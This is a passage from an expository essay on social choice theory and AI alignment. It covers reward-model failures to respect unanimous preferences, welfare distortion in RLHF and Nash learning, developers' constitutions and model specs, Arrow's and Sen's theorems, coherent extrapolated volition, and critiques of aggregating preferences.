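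In their example, with made-up labels for the features, answers differ only in detail and warmth. Answer P has detail 2 and warmth 1, Q has 1 and 1, and R has 0 and 0. Sixty per cent of raters like detail and warmth equally, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them R, Q, P. P beats Q by 60 to 40, and Q beats R by the same margin, so the best fit places Q's score halfway between the other two. A weighted sum of detail and warmth can do this only by ignoring warmth, because Q is halfway between P and R in detail but has the same warmth as P.

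Another response, R′, has slightly less detail than R but more warmth, and the gain in warmth is twice the loss in detail. The first group prefers R′ to R because it is warmer, and the second group prefers it because it has less detail. But the reward model's score depends only on detail, so R′ scores below R. Adding R′ to the training data, with near-copies of P and Q to keep the balance, hardly changes the weights if the differences are small enough. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and a comparison between nearly identical responses has little influence on them even when everybody agrees.

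Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that this failure matters more when the voters are principles, an arrangement Conitzer and colleagues had also suggested. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model compares answers according to written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, so the failure may matter little in practice for them, but a handful of principles will often agree. Overruling them could mean giving a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

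Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a simple neural network with one hidden layer. But they prove that weighted sums respect unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. Better choice of training data might therefore reduce the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a training algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard method. The impossibility proofs don't show how often real reward models violate unanimity.

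These results also complicate the jury design, because a voting rule might produce a ranking that no reward model of the chosen kind can represent, and training would then distort it. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that selects only from rankings the model can represent and never reverses a unanimous preference.

### What pairwise comparisons can't reveal

A developer who wants to maximise total welfare also needs to know how strongly people feel, and comparisons give only limited evidence of this. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose more consistently when they care more. A person who prefers an answer by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by 4 units picks it 98% of the time.

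Suppose a third of raters prefer X by 4 units, and the rest prefer Y by 1.05 units and so pick X 26% of the time. X wins half of the comparisons. If a third instead prefer Y by 4 units and the rest prefer X by 1.05, X again wins half. X gives more total welfare in the first population and Y in the second, but the win rates are identical. Halpern and colleagues note that collecting two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can reveal much more under certain assumptions.

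Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare a developer could lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, somebody who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. For large β, the bounds are:

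| Method | Free to move away from the original model | Required to stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited, depending on how pairs are sampled |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

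When β is 5, the exact lower bound for any method is about 2.5, so every method has some population for which it delivers only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

Nash learning reaches the best possible bound by doing without a reward model. It trains a chatbot against versions of itself, moving it toward one whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any other chatbot. If training is free to change the model by any amount, the result for each prompt is a maximal lottery. With the 23 voters, Nash learning would therefore give answer B most of the time, while RLHF on the same data would favour C.

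The bounds are for the worst case, and real populations may be easier to satisfy. They also assume that everyone's utilities fit the same scale from 0 to 1, which is an interpersonal comparison. A good average can also hide large losses for some people.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined those losses using 2,387 people's preferences among chatbot answers. Under RLHF, the random-rater lottery, and even the model that maximised total welfare, some people did worse than they would have if the system had chosen at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everybody prevented this harm but lowered the average, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate. In theory, the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable welfare because it favours a majority with mild preferences over a minority with intense ones, but the loss was limited in the four datasets the researchers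 tested. They leave open who should set the minimum and decide how much each person counts.

### How developers set values in 2026

In practice, the companies still make these decisions themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Several Claude models are among the authors, who thank external reviewers for feedback. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic also consulted experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Consulting experts does not aggregate the public's preferences. Anthropic had earlier experimented with a constitution based on public input, which Conitzer and colleagues praised as a more principled approach.

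OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

OpenAI has tried something closer to a public vote. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI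 adopted some of the changes and set others aside.

This process collected rankings, as the jury design would, but OpenAI describes no voting rule for combining them and leaves disagreement among participants to future research. The 80% figure doesn't show how serious that disagreement is, because it could mean that everybody disagrees with the Spec on a fifth of the comparisons, or that a fifth of people disagree with it on nearly all of them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described further investment in public feedback of this kind. A commentary in Lawfare leaves open whether outsiders who examine Anthropic's constitution for Claude will have any real authority to amend it.

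## Whether an aggregate could count as the will of humanity

Some proposals for advanced AI ask for more than a defensible voting rule. They want the system to do what humanity wants, which assumes that humanity wants something. Arrow's theorem is the usual reason for doubting this, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If humanity has a collective will, it is an aggregate of individual preferences.
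2. An acceptable aggregate has to come from a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions.
3. No rule meets them all.
4. So humanity has no collective will.

The political scientist William Riker made a well-known argument of this kind in 1982, against the idea that elections reveal what the people want.

Arrow proved that no rule for aggregating preferences meets all his conditions, so critics have to dispute his assumptions instead. Rousseau would have denied that a collective will is an aggregate of preferences, because he thought the general will aimed at the common good and could differ from the sum of what individuals wanted. But people also disagree about the common good, so most proposals for AI still ask people what they want.

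It is easier to deny that an acceptable rule must meet every one of Arrow's conditions. Maskin weakens IIA, Harsanyi adds up utilities, and Buchanan saw no reason why a group should have a consistent ranking. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that the theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as the impossibility of comparing different people's preferences. (An AI might learn a great deal about how strongly people feel, but it would still need a scale on which to compare them.)

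The argument also has a gap, because a rule that fails on some preference profiles may still work on the one humanity actually has. A committee that agrees unanimously has a view even though its members might have disagreed, so it isn't obvious why a real will would have to come from a rule that works whatever people want, as a sceptic could insist.

A better argument for scepticism starts from the rules that are possible once we relax one of the conditions. Three of these rules gave different winners for the 23 voters, and it is hard to say which winner was the voters' will. On this view, the problem is that humanity's preferences can be aggregated in too many ways.

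### Arrow and Sen applied to RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the sceptical argument to RLHF. It argues that Arrow's theorem would apply to any way of combining raters' feedback, even if the raters perfectly represented the users. It adds Sen's 1970 theorem about individual rights, which shows that no rule can handle every combination of individual preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over some private choice of their own.

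Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. Every outcome therefore violates either one man's right or their unanimous preference.

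Mishra concludes that any AI trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen proved something weaker. His theorem guarantees a conflict only in some preference profiles, and in the example of Prude and Lewd, the conflict arises because each cares about what the other reads. If users cared only about the answers they received themselves, and a chatbot could answer each of them differently, their private preferences wouldn't clash.

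He advises developers to publish their voting rules, ideally after agreeing on a common one, and to build models for narrower groups of users. Publishing the rules makes sense regardless of the theorems, because otherwise two companies with identical feedback could produce different models without anyone knowing why. Narrower groups help only to the extent that their members agree, since Arrow's theorem applies even to a group of two.

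Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit are more optimistic. According to aashishreddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, they want AI to act on the values that society broadly shares and to fall back on individual rights where people disagree. The essay objects that Sen's theorem is a problem for this approach too, and the book example supports the objection. Prude and Lewd agree about only one pair of options, and using their rights to settle the other two pairs produces the cycle.

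### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is the main attempt to define a will of humanity that an AI could act on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that, under CEV, a superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would do so only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

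People already extrapolate each other's wishes. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the fridge. A more ambitious extrapolation is that someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Yudkowsky wants to avoid making present mistakes permanent. A superintelligence programmed directly with the values of the ancient Greeks, for example, would have pursued glorious deaths in battle.

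The AI should leave things alone where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it shouldn't interfere with those. If people's extrapolated wishes seem to agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad method of extrapolation.

In Arrow's terms, CEV does without a complete ranking and relies on extrapolation to remove much of the disagreement. If agreement must be unanimous, one person can block anything, and better reasoning may not remove the holdouts. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children, and so that humanity should die out. If agreement requires only a large majority, cycles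 can return because there are so many possible futures.

Leaving the rest alone works for pizza, because everyone can have their own, but not for shared questions such as whether to allow factory farming. A superintelligence that does nothing about factory farming lets it continue, which is what one side wants. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the same point about incomplete rankings in general. The system still has to act, so it must use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. Eckersley favours incomplete rankings for high-stakes decisions, but lists several ways to act on them, including doing nothing and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal.

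CEV can also take account of how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This requires interpersonal comparisons of preference strength. Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" is an alternative that gives the supporters of each view limited influence and lets them use more of it on the issues they care about most. Vegans could then protect animals by giving way on other matters, since few people in a world of plenty would care much about being able to harm animals.

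Bargaining of this sort needs a baseline, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, each party then has a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this gives enormous power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, Hell is worth −100. Without a deal, everyone else faces a 99% chance of Heaven and a 1% chance of Hell:

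0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone, and the other 99% would do better to accept, because being hurt would be worse for them than having nothing.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The objection doesn't affect extrapolation. With a baseline where the AI does nothing if talks fail, the 1% couldn't threaten anyone with Hell. But that baseline favours people who are already doing well, and the parties would already need a baseline to bargain over which one to use.

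Arbital also considers what to do if 90% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish enough to endorse hurting artificial people. As a safeguard, it suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. That may be prudent, but the AI would then follow the will of humanity only if its builders and funders approved.

### Who counts and who decides

Baum's main objection is that designers who adopt social choice to avoid imposing their own ethics have to impose some anyway, before any bargaining begins. They have to decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure those views, and how to aggregate them, and different decisions produce different collective views. The process can't make these decisions itself, because its results depend on how somebody set it up. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men,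 who already had it, voted to give it to them.

How preferences are measured can by itself change the result enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value gains and losses that come later. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Extrapolation is meant to remove such inconsistencies, but it requires further choices, such as whether people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long.

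Baum's most striking example of standing concerns posthumans, the possible technologically enhanced successors to humanity. He imagines a superintelligence that runs the world according to humanity's CEV. Present humans may well prefer to stay as they are, and he cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancements. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5 billion of today's people want no successors, 3 billion want them, and there would be 20 billion successors, all glad to exist. Humanity stays as it is by 5 billion votes to 3 billion if only present people count, but the successors come into existence by 23 billion to 5 billion if they count too.

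Counting everyone who will ever exist doesn't settle the matter, because the decision determines who will exist, and most of the people who exist under each outcome approve of it. If there are no successors, the only voters are today's 8 billion people, and most of them approve of having none. If there are successors, 23 billion of the 28 billion voters approve of having them.

Giving AI systems standing would raise a similar problem, since anyone able to copy them could create enough to outvote humanity. Who has standing can also change after the design is finished. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that if an AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, somebody could change the AI's values by killing people they disagree with.

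Arbital defends including only living humans in CEV. It argues that if animals also deserve a say, extrapolated humans will realise this and give them one, whereas including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent. It admits that the same reasoning could justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. It therefore adds a political argument, that living people can object to being left out and animals can't. Yet small children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, and CEV includes them partly because ignoring them would be unkind. A reader commenting on the page lists other options, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice.

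Baum accepts that these problems also arise outside social choice. A designer who programs an AI to maximise welfare still has to decide whose welfare counts.

### Fair procedures

A procedure may not need to be uniquely correct to be legitimate. Most people accept that the winner of an election may govern, though few think their country's voting system is the only acceptable one or that it reveals a general will. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes a similar view of AI. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral principles.

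In *A Matter of Principle*, which presents work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) goes further and argues that AI should follow whatever principles fair processes produce, because its operation has to be justified to the people it affects, and they have different beliefs about what is valuable. On this view, AI doesn't need a collective will to follow, so Gabriel can answer the sceptical argument without rejecting any of its premises.

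Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that Gabriel and Keeling only replace the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that elections should be free, and they could presumably agree to reject a procedure that consulted only one company's employees. Baum's question about standing is harder to answer this way, because animals and future people can't take part in an agreement about the procedure.

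Current training methods are not obviously fair procedures. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial answers enough political legitimacy. So Gabriel's argument supports procedures that developers would still have to build.

### Voting on principles

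A fair procedure that produced principles, instead of a ranking of answers, might seem to avoid Arrow's problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that it doesn't. Suppose three people vote on two principles and on what follows from them:

| | Adults should be free to risk their own health | If so, a chatbot should help them plan extreme fasts | A chatbot should help adults plan extreme fasts |
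|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both principles and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent collective judgments if it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, treats people equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. The requirement to use only the votes on one proposition plays much the same role as IIA.

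If the three vote on the principles alone and accept whatever follows, the chatbot helps with the fast, but if they vote only on the conclusion, it refuses. Both methods are reasonable, so whoever chooses between them decides what the chatbot does.

Even a consistent set of principles leaves many cases open, so somebody still has to interpret them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training.

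### Rejecting preferences as the aim

Some critics think that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy aggregate preferences even if we could combine them well. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are evidence of what people value, not the goal itself. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that they think such a model would be right, all things considered. They also doubt that any AI could work out and optimise everyone's preferences, or that any developer would have an incentive to build an impartial system that did. Trying to do so would risk concentrating enormous power in one place.

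Under one proposal, many different AI systems would each follow norms suited to their role, and the people affected would negotiate those norms. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others.

People may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can use separate systems where others are barely affected, and that AI could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. They also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a single scale for ranking every possible outcome, which is persuasive because people can accept the same safety standard for different reasons. Hypothetical agreement is less promising, because working out what people would agree to is a modest form of extrapolation, and somebody has to decide who the parties are. Real negotiations also favour people with more bargaining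 power, which caused the problem in Cederborg's example. Separate systems don't help when one person's AI seriously harms other people, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise as the most dangerous kind of disagreement.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry that if the parties to a negotiation held bad values, they would agree to endorse them. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and note that raters tend to reward flattery more than correction. They propose instead a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, with room for cultural differences beyond it.

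One objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be tested externally, as accuracy can be checked against reality, while views about gender roles can only be collected from people. This is a good reason to think developers can measure the floor, but choosing it is still a value judgment, as Kazeev and Phan admit. The floor also leaves a lot undecided. By their figures, corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model can accurately describe the harm this punishment does, but accuracy and lawfulness don't determine whether the model should help a parent who still wants to use it. Developers would still need some way to choose between people's values in disagreements that the floor doesn't settle.

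Spizzirri's objection is more fundamental. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to use in an aggregation rule. He concludes that no fixed specification of values is enough for robust alignment, and that an AI's values should stay open to revision. He says that incomplete rankings only postpone choices, but an AI with revisable values would face the same choices, because it has to act between revisions. Some weights are also better than others, even if none are uniquely correct. For example, a government would be wrong to spend everything on opera and nothing on hospitals, even though no formula gives the right balance.

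Großmann adds that an AI may change the values it is supposed to follow. If millions of people talk to a chatbot every day, their views may shift towards the ones it expresses, and they will then approve of it more in the next round of feedback. Developers could respond by repeating the process regularly, as democracies repeat elections, and by including people who rarely use the system. But a new round of votes wouldn't show whether good arguments or daily repetition had changed people's minds.
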